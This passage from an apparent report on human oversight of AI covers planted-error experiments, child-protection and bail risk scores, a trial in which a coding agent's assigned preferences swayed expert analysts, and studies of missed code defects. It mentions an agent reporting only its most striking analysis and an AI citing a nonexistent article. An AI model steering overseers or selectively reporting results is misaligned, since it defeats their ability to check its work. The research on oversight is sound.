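The table gives this chance for each level of reliability in the trial. The 70% is an assumption for illustration.

| AI reliability | How often they disagree | How often she is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34% | 21% |
| 60% | 46% | 61% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 0% | 70% | 100% |

At first, she should almost always defer to the AI, because she is the one who is wrong in four out of five disagreements. Later, she should keep her own answer. Forming a judgement first helps her only if she knows which situation she is in, and if nobody tells her the right answers, her only clue is that she disagrees with the AI more often than before. When the AI's reliability drops from 90% to 60%, disagreements rise from 34% to 46% of cases. Even with a careful tally, she would need roughly 130 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. She could detect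 the fall to 0% in about 13 cases, so the physicians in the trial had a fair chance of noticing by the end if they were keeping track.

When there are only two possible answers, an AI that is always wrong will match any wrong answer a physician gives. A physician who misreads the mismatched cues writes down the wrong diagnosis, sees the same one from the AI, and so has less reason to listen again. This could explain why judging first didn't help in the last stage, although the published figures aren't enough to confirm it.

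In another trial, it also mattered little whether the doctor or the AI went first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested different ways for clinicians and AI to work together on a diagnosis. Life reports that the 70 American doctors scored 85% on written cases when the AI gave the first opinion, 82% when it gave the second and 75% when they used conventional resources without AI. These scores show that the AI helped the doctors, but not that the doctors improved on the AI's answers.

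The heart-sound trial has limits, which Neely also lists. It tested a single skill in a laboratory, 38% of the physicians were still in training, and the AI failed far more abruptly than most real systems do. A sudden collapse is easier to notice than a gradual one, so physicians might do worse with a system that lost a percentage point of accuracy every month. But that system would still be right most of the time, so trusting it would do less harm.

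### Errors that look right and errors nobody expects

An overseer can miss an error because she would have made it herself, such as the answer that the ball costs 10 cents. She can also miss an error because it is so unlike a human one that she doesn't think to look for it. The students in Kandul and colleagues' experiment had this problem with the moon landings, because their experience of human players was a poor guide to when the AI would crash.

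People may fall back on that experience because they expect an AI to resemble them. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), Kevin He, Ran Shorrer and Mengjia Xia asked people to make economic choices, for example about taking risks, and to predict what a generative AI would choose on a user's behalf. The predictions were closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose, and individuals tended to predict that the AI would choose as they had. The experiment did not measure whether people can detect mistakes, because such choices have no single right answer.

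It does suggest how an overseer might check the wrong cases. A doctor with an hour to review forty plans can't check them all closely. If she assumes that DocBot makes mistakes on the same cases she finds hard, she will spend her time on the patient with five interacting illnesses and approve the plan for the simple chest infection with little checking. That is sensible if DocBot's errors are mostly in complicated cases, but if it sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms, the error is as likely to be in the simple plan, where she will miss it.

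Detecting an error also takes skill, which an overseer may lose if the machine does most of the work. The evidence on this is mixed. Life describes a Polish study of 1,443 colonoscopies in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers could not establish that AI caused the drop, since other things may have changed over the same period. A 2026 Norwegian study of 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies found no significant change, but 13 doctors are too few to rule out a modest loss of skill. Deskilling is a possibility worth monitoring, which hospitals could do by occasionally having doctors work with the AI turned off.

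### How typical these failures are

In all of these studies, the AI was wrong far more often than a product on sale would be, and in two of them the researchers picked mistakes they expected to fool people. The results help identify what can go wrong, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary use.

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, discussed at the start, is a better guide to the average, because most of its 106 experiments were not designed to mislead participants. It found that when the AI was better at the task, adding a person tended to make the results worse. When people were better, they tended to benefit from working with the AI. Combinations of people and AI performed worse than the better of the two alone in tasks that required a decision, and their results were significantly more favourable in tasks that involved creating something, such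 as a text. Oversight belongs with the decision tasks, because an overseer has to decide whether an output should stand.

The puzzle experiment roughly fits this pattern. Its chatbot was right half the time and people alone 46% of the time, so neither was much better than the other, and people with access to the chatbot were right about 51% of the time. That is a gain of one point over the chatbot. The heart-sound trial fits too. The physicians lowered the accuracy of the AI when it was very good and raised it when it was useless. Both cases suggest that an overseer's value depends less on how vigilant she is than on whether she knows more than the machine does about the case in front of her. (Child-protection workers who caught erroneous risk scores, described in the next section, had exactly this advantage.)

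Later summaries of the medical research report similar results. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a column by a hospital physician, cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI did 7 percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately. It also cites a system that correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 simulated cases, while physicians correctly diagnosed 78.1%. If that system performed as well on real patients, a doctor reviewing its diagnoses would be in the situation where the meta-analysis found the largest losses.

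Lower accuracy does not necessarily lead to worse health. The same column mentions a Kenyan trial in which AI improved diagnoses without significantly reducing the number of failed treatments. Many diagnostic errors don't change what the doctor prescribes, and some patients would have the same outcome whatever the doctor did. Planted-error experiments count errors, so the harm from a missed error (M) and the harm from a wrongful override (R) must be estimated separately. The preprint that Hudes describes did count harmful decisions, but these were made on paper, not in patient care.

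### What made people better at it

Shaw and Nave's third experiment had the largest effect. Some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. They overrode 42.3% of the chatbot's faulty answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without money or feedback. They also followed more of its correct answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%.

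So c went up and w went down: people became better at telling good answers from bad. If every override of a faulty answer was right, the error rate above which people improved on the chatbot fell from about 38% to about 16%. That is a large improvement, but most systems on the market have error rates below 16%, so people would still not improve on them.

The experiment does not show whether the money or the feedback was responsible, but money alone is the less likely explanation. In the film experiments, the prospect of gaining or losing 10 cents led people to consult the AI less, and raised the share of correct answers from 11% to 16% in one study and from 7% to 14% in another. Both were still well below the roughly 27% among people who had no AI. Feedback is harder to provide than money. People can notice within a few puzzles that a chatbot is wrong half the time, but a doctor might get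 feedback on a hundred of DocBot's plans before she sees one failure.

Time pressure made people less likely to correct wrong answers. When participants in the second experiment had only 30 seconds per puzzle, they corrected just 6.2% of the faulty answers they had asked for. Giving overseers enough time is a simple remedy, and one of the few that a deployer could adopt without new technology, but it is expensive, so a manager may be tempted to skip it.

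Another approach is to vary how much help the AI gives. Zana Buçinca, Krzysztof Gajos and Maja Malaya built a system that may show a full recommendation, show part of an explanation or withhold its answer, depending on the case. According to AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations*, a press release from Harvard, the system takes into account how skilled the person seems to be, how much she enjoys thinking hard and how confident the AI is. Through reinforcement learning, it tries different kinds of help and comes to favour those that lead to better results. Its designers can have it aim for accurate decisions now or for what the person learns over time.

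In two online experiments, with 316 and 964 people, participants chose the best form of exercise for fictitious patients. Those who used the version of the AI assistance designed for accuracy made significantly better decisions than those who always received a recommendation with an explanation. In many cases, people and the AI together did better than either alone. Oversight is supposed to produce this result, but in most experiments it doesn't.

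This remedy is the most promising because it addresses the problem in the table above, where the physician doesn't know when to trust herself. A system that withholds its recommendation when its confidence is low makes that choice for her. But this works only if the system's confidence is low when its recommendation is likely to be wrong. If DocBot had high confidence in its tenfold overdose, it would show the full recommendation and the doctor would see nothing unusual. The experiments also tested members of the public choosing between Pilates and weightlifting, and nobody has yet shown that the gains carry over to professionals with a queue of patients.

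Adaptive support also moves some control from the overseer to the system. Article 14 requires that she be able to interpret and override the output, but she can't override an answer she never sees. This does no harm if she makes the decision herself whenever the system withholds its answer. But she is then making decisions with occasional advice rather than overseeing the system, and someone else must check whether it withholds answers when it should.

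A hospital could combine the parts that seem to work by planting errors itself. Airport security systems already insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of ordinary bags and immediately show the screener whether she spotted them. Similarly, DocBot could add a few plans with known errors to each doctor's queue, stop them before they reached a patient and immediately show her what she had missed. She would get feedback without waiting for someone to be hurt, and she would have a reason to keep looking even if the real plans were nearly always right. The hospital could measure her correction rate and, by mixing in plans it knew to be sound, her wrongful override rate. The planted errors would have to resemble the ones DocBot really makes, or she would learn to catch the wrong errors.

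## Oversight at work: child-protection screening and bail decisions

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a software fault caused errors in a system that helps decide which families to investigate for child neglect. Nobody would deliberately introduce such errors for an experiment, but the fault allowed De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, to examine whether the people who screen calls to the county's hotline had corrected them. The screeners often had, which is some of the strongest evidence from a real workplace that overseers can catch a machine's mistakes.

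### A fault that tested the screeners

A screener decides whether a caseworker should visit a family and investigate. State law requires an investigation if a report alleges abuse, so screeners have a choice only about other reports, most of which concern neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that drew on public records about everyone named in a report, such as criminal records and earlier contact with child services. The model estimated how likely each child was to go into care or to be the subject of another report, and the screener saw the highest result as a score from 1 to 20. If any child's score for going into care was 18 or more, the tool marked the investigation as mandatory, but a screener could still turn the report down if a supervisor approved.

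Database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the model might treat a mother whom neighbours had reported three times as if nobody had ever reported her. After the county found the fault, researchers could recalculate each score from the correct records and compare it with the one the screener had seen. The recalculated scores are imperfect because records change as a case develops. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were more than 12 points too low.

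Screeners clearly paid attention to the tool. They sent about 45% of reports for investigation both before and after it was introduced, but they chose different ones. Among reports that deserved the mandatory mark, the share they sent rose from 58% to 71%.

However, screeners did not follow the scores blindly. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. Reports that should have been marked mandatory were about equally likely to lead to an investigation regardless of the score shown.

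The caseworkers who visit families never see the score, so they provide a separate check (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*). Among the investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, caseworkers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the rest. So the screeners had mostly picked families who needed attention.

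Screeners did less well when the score was too high. They referred 66% of all reports marked mandatory for investigation, and 57% of the reports that should not have been marked. This means they overrode 43% of the wrong marks and, if few marks were wrong, about a third of the correct ones. If these were the correction and wrongful override rates, the screeners would have improved on the marks only if more than 40% of the marks had been wrong.

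But this test is too harsh, because the recalculated score predicts what may happen to a child, while the screener has to decide whether to send someone now. If a caseworker investigated the same complaint last week, the screener may be right to turn down a report with a correct score of 19. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the county did not expect screeners to follow the score every time. Their study shows that screeners responded to information missing from the score, but it can't establish the true value of either rate.

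### Another route to the facts

The screeners had heard the call and could open the family's records. The fault had corrupted the numbers that went into the model but not the records, so anyone who looked up the mother would find the three earlier reports. A screener who read the file could see reason to worry about the children without suspecting that the score was wrong.

Screeners apparently corrected many scores without discovering the fault. The tool displayed a score without the facts behind it, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think displaying those facts might have exposed the zeros. It might also have led screeners to rely on the display instead of opening the file, and they would then have missed more families.

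The fault was also easy to work around, because people could look up the facts it hid. The file would have been less help if the model had given too little weight to a correctly recorded fact, or if the county's own records had been wrong. To make useful overrides, an overseer needs information that was not affected by the cause of the machine's error, and the student forecasters in Zurich had no such information.

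The screeners knew what to look for in a file because they had done the job without a score. People who join later may not learn this. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2022 study of a child-abuse hotline, found that less-experienced workers' decisions were closer to the score than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool arrived. Closer agreement isn't necessarily worse, since senior workers may have bad habits. But child-welfare agencies have high turnover, which could be enough to remove an agency's most independent overseers within a few years.

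### Who narrowed the racial gap?

Black families in the United States are much more likely than white families to face an investigation, and the county adopted the tool partly to reduce racial bias. Researchers disagree about whether the tool or the screeners made decisions more equal.

GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), the researchers' summary of their own study, credits screeners with reducing racial disparities. The study found that the tool's recommendations alone were more racially disparate than the decisions screeners made when using it.

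Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the tool with narrowing the racial gap in investigations, based on 79,725 reports from before and after its introduction. Before, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a black child than one involving a white child. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among reports with the same score and similar characteristics, it fell from 6.4 points to 3.3. They object that a comparison with the tool deciding alone is purely theoretical, because the county never meant to use it that way. That is true, but a test of oversight needs that comparison.

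Both findings can be right, because they use different baselines. Suppose there are 100 reports about black children and 100 about white children. Screeners working alone investigate 50 and 39, a gap of 11. The tool alone would investigate 54 and 36, a gap of 18. If the mandatory mark then prompts screeners to investigate three white families they would otherwise have let go, they investigate 50 and 42, a gap of 8. The tool has narrowed the screeners' gap, and the screeners have narrowed the tool's. (The 18 is an assumption, while the fall from 11 to 8 roughly matches the estimate by Rittenhouse and colleagues.)

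The gap shrank most, by 6 points or about 65%, among the highest-scoring reports, where screeners had the least freedom because most reports carried the mandatory mark. The gap among these reports stayed smaller in later years, while the overall gap fell sharply at first and then partly returned. The need for a supervisor's approval seems to have made screeners screen out high-risk white families less often.

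Some evidence supports letting screeners depart from the score, and some supports making it harder for them to do so. But making it harder also discourages them from rejecting a mark that is wrong. Someone has to decide how high to set the cut-off, and the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the tool, examines how such design choices can amount to policy decisions.

One reason for caution is that the county did not introduce the tool at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. Another is that Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool, as they disclose. The data also end in 2019, and the county has updated the model since the period of the fault.

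In a randomised trial elsewhere, Grimon and Mills gave some child-protection workers access to a risk score. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that this reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. Access to the score also reduced racial disparities, though only 4% of the children in that system were black. The trial compared workers with and without the score, so it shows that the tool helped the workers, but not how the tool would have performed alone.

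### When the decision hides the answer

A racial gap in investigations may partly reflect a difference in risk. To allow for this, Rittenhouse and colleagues compared children of different races with the same potential for future maltreatment, defined by whether they would have gone into care within six months if left at home. Among these children, the gap in investigations fell from around 9 or 10 percentage points to 6 or 7. The researchers could give only a range because, once the authorities step in, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

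Bail decisions also have the selective labels problem. Suppose a judge sets bail that a man accused of theft can't pay, so he stays in jail until his trial. Had he gone free, he might have committed another crime or he might have gone to work every day, and nobody can find out which. If the judge releases him and the police arrest him again, everyone can see the mistake. A researcher who counted only visible mistakes would therefore rank a judge who released nobody as the best.

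Ben-Michael and colleagues addressed this problem in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first court hearing, the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets a person go without depositing any money. Every case had a risk score from the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to predict whether a person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these predictions into a recommendation. The researchers randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation in each case, so the same judge decided some cases with it and others without it.

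To see why this helps, imagine 1,000 defendants in each group. Because chance decided who went into which, about the same number in each, N, would stay out of trouble if released. Nobody knows N. Suppose the judge releases 600 of these people when working alone and 590 when she sees the score. The numbers who needlessly face bail are then

N − 600 and N − 590

so seeing the score adds 10 needless demands for bail, whatever N is. If the number of people who commit a crime after release also falls from 150 to 145, the score has prevented 5 mistakes and caused 10, for a net increase of 5.

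The trial had no group in which the score alone determined the decision. The judge's decision differed from the score's recommendation in 516 of the 1,891 cases. In 357 of these, the judge released someone for whom the score recommended bail, and the researchers could see whether that person offended. In the other 159, the judge set bail where the score recommended release, so the result of releasing that person is unknown. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst results the score could have had. The range was narrow enough to be useful because the unknown cases made up only 8% of the total.

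### Judge, score and both

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Score recommended cash bail | 36% | 35% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| Decision differed from the recommendation | 30% | 24% |
| Judge released the person although the score recommended bail | 57% of such cases | 48% |
| Judge set bail although the score recommended release | 15% of such cases | 11% |

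The judge agreed with the score in about 76% of the cases in which she saw it and 70% of the cases in which she did not. The score therefore changed only a small share of her decisions, and most of her agreement with it was not deference. Both percentages come from the case counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues report.

Those changes did not make the judge more accurate. Seeing the score had no statistically significant effect on how often she released people who went on to commit a crime, how often she needlessly set bail, or the two kinds of mistake combined. The researchers describe the estimates as relatively precise, so a large benefit is unlikely.

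The score alone would have been harsher than the judge, leading to more needless demands for bail, with no clear sign that it would have prevented more crimes. Comparing the score alone with the judge who saw it gave similar results. By that measure, the oversight was effective, because putting a judge in charge of the score spared some people bail that they did not need.

The paper's abstract makes a slightly stronger claim, that replacing the judge with an algorithm "yields worse classification performance". For violent crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score alone would have made significantly more mistakes in total than the judge. For new crimes in general, the difference was clear only for non-white defendants. Across all defendants, the judge did better than the score if a needless demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as harmful as a release followed by a new crime.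 Below that ratio, the data do not show which was better. No weighting the researchers tried clearly favoured the score.

Whether a needless demand for bail does that much harm is partly a moral question. Someone who can't pay may lose a job or a home while in jail, and someone who can pay loses the use of the money for a while. The victim of a new crime might weigh the two mistakes differently.

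The analysis counts bail as correct if the defendant would have offended after an ordinary release. But some defendants pay the bail and offend anyway, so a decision can count as correct even if it prevents no crime. In an earlier analysis of the trial, Imai and colleagues separated people whose crimes bail would prevent from people who would offend either way. This distinction is closer to what a court wants to know, but it requires stronger assumptions.

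Ben-Michael and colleagues also searched for cases in which the judge should see the score. The best rule they found, showing it only for defendants with high scores on all three risks, would have lowered the error rate by about one percentage point. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, also did worse than the judge, but this is weak evidence about newer models. These results come from interim data in one county, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method rather than as final findings.

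Other courts have seen similar results. In *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the research on risk scores in criminal justice and concludes that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This is disappointing for anyone who hoped the scores would greatly reduce jail populations, but it also means that judges have not simply deferred to them.

### Overrides that favour some defendants

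Judges who don't always follow a risk score may still treat people unequally. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a 2019 working paper by Alex Albright on bail in Kentucky, where the racial gap in jailing grew after the state introduced risk scores. Judges in counties with more white residents followed the scores' recommendations more often. Judges also overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones. Online participants in Green and Chen's experiment showed a similar bias when they used a score.

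In Allegheny County, screeners faced the hurdle when they wanted to be more lenient than the tool, and this seems to have reduced the racial gap. In Kentucky, the harm came partly from judges who were harsher than the tool. A court with that problem could ask judges to justify setting bail for someone with a low score, since the unequal treatment occurs in those decisions. None of the studies described here tested this, and it might also discourage justified overrides.

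Whether people correct a wrong recommendation can also depend on the direction of the error. In Maryland, human errors made some sentencing recommendations wrong, and researchers found that judges tended to discount those that were too harsh but more readily followed those that were too lenient for violent offences. A single correction rate would hide this difference, and a court that checked only the harsh recommendations might overestimate how well its judges catch errors.

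### Time, feedback and accountability

The screeners could use their independent information only because they had time to look at it. De-Arteaga and colleagues list this time among the likely reasons for the screeners' success. But Rittenhouse and colleagues say that screeners may not have time to review every record in detail. Before it had the tool, the county could not tell whether screeners had looked at the records at all. If managers shortened the time for each call, screeners might correct fewer scores, even with the same access and authority.

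The screeners managed without feedback, normally hearing nothing more about a family after making a recommendation. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that learning the right answer after each case helps people judge their own accuracy and the AI's. This feedback may matter most when the person and the AI have the same information, because the person then has no extra facts to help her decide when to trust her own judgment. By contrast, a screener who sees three earlier reports in a family's file already has a good reason to doubt a low score.

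Unlike participants in most experiments, the screeners also had a supervisor who reviewed their recommendations, and a wrong decision could leave a child in danger. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their decisions. Their own study can't show how much accountability affected the screeners' decisions, because every screener worked under the same arrangements.

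Screeners and judges are more likely to hear about their mistakes when they were too lenient than when they were too harsh. A screener might learn that she wrongly turned down a report if the child later died or nearly died, but she would seldom hear about a family who went through a needless investigation. A judge may read in the newspaper about a crime by a man she released, but not about a man who lost his job because he couldn't pay bail. If they learn from this feedback, they will probably become harsher, whether or not that makes anyone safer. A court could correct the imbalance by running a trial like Dane County's and telling its judges how the score affected both kinds of mistake.

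## Expert analysts supervising AI agents

A judge who sees a risk score has one recommendation to accept or reject. An AI agent works in many steps, such as running code and searching files, and makes many small choices before anyone sees a result. If DocBot were an agent, it might choose which of a patient's records to read and which treatments to compare before showing the doctor a plan. She could reject the plan, but she might never learn that other records would have led to a different one.

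The same thing happens in data analysis. Suppose an economist asks a coding agent whether the minimum wage affects employment. The agent might study teenagers or adults. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) treats such choices as a form of selection that affects what the results mean. If the minimum wage had no effect, and the agent tested both age groups but reported only the more striking result, the chance of a false alarm would rise from 5% to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, assuming the two tests are independent. The economist could check every line of the reported analysis and find nothing wrong.

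An analyst who makes four choices between two options can produce 16 different analyses, and one who makes ten can produce 1,024. AI agents also differ in how they make these choices. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two agents to pick, from several defensible approaches, the one whose result best matched a hypothesis. One agent cut its use of a standard adjustment called two-way fixed effects from 67% to 45%, while the other raised it from 36% to 56%.

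### A coin toss sets the agent's preference

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial that examined whether experts make these choices themselves or the agent makes them. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published the trial in October 2026. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, which uses data to work out what causes what, evaluated an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had to recommend whether the cooperative should expand the programme.

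Each analyst had to make four decisions, each with two defensible options. For example, they could measure crop yield per hectare or yield per dollar spent, as Turner (2026) explains in *AI advice and expert judgment*. If the programme taught farmers to waste less fertiliser, yield per dollar might improve while yield per hectare stayed the same.

A coin toss, which participants did not know about, determined which option the agent would favour for each decision and for the final recommendation. The agent made the best honest case for that option. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, the agent could not misrepresent the data and had to change its position if the evidence contradicted it.

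The agreement rates for the four decisions come from Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report.

| Decision | Options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs | 92% |
| How to weight the data | Two weighting schemes | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in level, or compare changes over time | 82% |
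| Which farms to cover | All members, or only those in the programme | 81% |

On average, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Some of them would have picked that option anyway. If 86% choose an option when the agent favours it, and 14% choose it when the agent favours the other one, the agent's effect is 72 percentage points, the trial's main estimate. Assuming nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, about 72 choices in 100 depended on which option the agent favoured. The other 28 would have been the same either way, and half of them matched the agent's option by chance.

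If the four decisions in an analysis were independent, about 55% of analysts would have followed the agent on all four, compared with 6% by chance.

Some participants had already expressed a preference before the agent argued for an option. Mediafax reports that they switched in 60% of cases when the agent favoured the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them. This difference suggests that the agent caused most of the switching. These analysts may not have held their first opinions strongly, since someone who says she would probably use yield per hectare is not very committed to it. Even so, having an opinion first gave them limited protection against the agent's influence, as it did for the physicians who classified heart sounds.

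### How the agent could decide the recommendation

The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it did not. In the main statistical model, the effect was 17 percentage points (p = 0.069).

TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian article, adds that this test was one-sided, so it looked for an effect in only one direction. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value. The result therefore implies a 95% margin of error of about 22 points either way, so the true effect could be slightly negative or as large as 39 points. The agent may also have led people to recommend a policy that their own estimate did not support, but that finding could easily be due to chance (p = 0.110).

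The agent may have had more influence on the recommendation through the earlier decisions. Participants knew that the programme had to raise productivity by about 3 to 4% to be worth expanding, so their estimate largely settled what they should recommend. Suppose the threshold is 3.5%, the least favourable set of choices gives an estimate of 2%, and each choice that favours the programme adds one percentage point. One such choice leaves the estimate below the threshold, at 3%, but a second raises it to 4%. An analyst who ignored the agent's final advice could still reach the same conclusion from her own figures, because the agent had helped her choose how to calculate them.

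The results fit this explanation. The agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. However, this analysis was exploratory and covered at most 50 people, so the exact figure may differ in another trial.

An overseer who reviews only the final recommendation may therefore judge correctly that it follows from the estimate but miss the earlier choices that determined the estimate.

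### Following a defensible option is not an error

Neither option was wrong here, unlike in the planted-error experiments, so the correction rate and the wrongful override rate do not apply to analysts' decisions to follow or resist the agent. As TecnoAndroid points out, an analyst can accept a sound argument without giving up their independence.

The influence can still do harm if many people use the same agent. Suppose ten teams evaluate the farm programme, each with a different human assistant whose preferences are as random as a coin toss. All ten teams will choose the same measure of productivity only 0.2% of the time. If they all use an agent with the same preference and follow it 86% of the time, they will all agree 22% of the time. A minister who sees ten teams agree may take this as strong evidence that the choice is sound, when much of the agreement comes from the agent they share.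 In a report on a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, Anthropic similarly warns that AI's distinctive analytical choices could shape what researchers believe about the economy and society.

The trial did not compare the agent with a human colleague, so it cannot show whether experts respond differently to AI than to a person. Earlier results are too mixed to predict the answer. Greek teachers corrected an unfairly harsh mark less when they thought an algorithm had proposed it, while people given hypothetical predictions responded slightly more to human experts than to AI.

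Another group of analysts could work with a human assistant who writes the same code and gives the same arguments. If they also followed the assistant 86% of the time, that would suggest experts treat any capable assistant this way, whether human or AI. Many teams sharing one agent would still be a concern, because human assistants' preferences vary more than those of copies of the same software.

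### Whose judgement was it?

After the task, participants recalled most of their decisions accurately. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. But when the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments at least once, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

These figures do not prove that people were unaware of the agent's influence. Someone who has to explain why she chose yield per hectare will naturally give a farming reason, even if she first heard it from the agent. Some of the arguments are also standard, and an analyst might have thought of them alone. Comparing people's accounts with their choices gives better evidence. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had about as much influence on analysts who considered the recommendation their own as on those who gave the agent most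 of the credit. As in research on the sense of control, people's feeling that they had made the decision was a poor guide to what had determined it.

A company that wants to know whether its analysts think independently should therefore test them rather than rely on asking them. It could randomise the agent's preferences, as this trial did, and see whether the analysts' choices change.

### How far to trust the result

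Anthropic was studying its own product and has a commercial interest in how people see Claude. The main finding is not especially flattering, and the researchers registered their four main estimates, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards. But the company chose the task and the software. Independent researchers should repeat the trial, preferably with agents from several companies.

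The researchers had also made the agents' preferences stronger than usual to measure their effect. In ordinary work, an agent may mention both options or have no clear preference. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* notes that the trial covered only one task. The cooperative was fictional, so its decision affected nobody. Experts who had spent years studying a real programme might be harder to persuade.

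The trial also had 11 participants who worked without an agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 who used one, and 6 of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with 3 of the 50. The 11 had chosen to work without an agent and were less experienced on average, which may explain their higher error rate.

The trial also cannot show how experts' choices would have differed without an agent, because the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to work alone. It compares an agent that favours one option with an agent that favours the other. If most experts would choose yield per hectare without an agent, an agent that favours it would change few decisions.

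### When people stop checking

Researchers can test whether people find an agent's mistakes when the task has a right answer. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 12 regular AI users about when they checked the AI's work. They checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, and when the system had done well before. Some checked less on purpose, while others realised only afterwards that they had, including one who found that an AI had cited an article that did not exist.

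The researchers then had 36 people each complete six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, had an error that made automatic checks fail in another third, and had a silent defect that the checks missed in the rest. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges, but the defective version ignored refunds. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

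Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases they went beyond the required automatic checks, but in only 40 did they test for something specific that could go wrong in the task. Those tests exposed the defect in 35 cases. In five of the 35, the participant saw the evidence but did not recognise what it meant. Participants fixed 26 of the 30 defects they recognised this way, and two more by other means.

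So most failures came from checking the wrong things. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent whether its code was correct, would not reveal the missing refunds, even though either check would look like oversight in a company's records.

People rarely noticed that their checks had been inadequate. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the program met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. They also spent longer on the tasks where they succeeded, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. Success itself may partly explain these differences, because repairing a defect takes time and finding one gives people reason to think they checked thoroughly.

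The detection rate rose from 28% in the first round of tasks to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results. This feedback may have helped, but practice could have had the same effect, and the study had no group without feedback for comparison. One participant said the results made them suspect a trap, which programmers at work have less reason to do.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a failed check, but 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with detection rates from 8% to 75%. If the pattern is real, a single success is enough to make people relax again, which would be a serious problem with an agent that is right most of the time.

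The study reports a correction rate of 39% but not how often people broke correct code, so it cannot show how often the agent would have to be wrong for this kind of review to improve its work.

### Approving an agent's actions

Many agents ask for permission before they act. In an article on trustworthy agents, Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to these requests when a task requires dozens of actions. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents that operate websites, also found that repeated confirmations were a heavy burden. It recommends showing users what the agent has inspected, so that they do more than approve its choices.

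Claude Code has a mode in which the user approves a whole plan before the agent starts. This reduces interruptions and lets the user see some judgement calls before any results exist. But the analysts in Anthropic's trial discussed their decisions with the agent and still mostly chose what it favoured. Users could likewise accept the agent's preference if its plan presents one good option with a strong argument for it.

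As with the Durham police and their risk scores, a high approval rate alone would not prove that users are careless. The amount of work agents produce is more informative. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. If reviewing an hour of an agent's work took ten minutes, reviewing all of it would fill the working day. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the week. Anthropic uses AI far more than most companies, but others that adopt agents on this scale will also have to decide which work to leave unreviewed.

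### Does using agents weaken their overseers?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the way companies build and use agents damages the skills people need to oversee them. They start from the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. When a machine does most of the work, its operator gets less practice, so she is less prepared when she has to take over.

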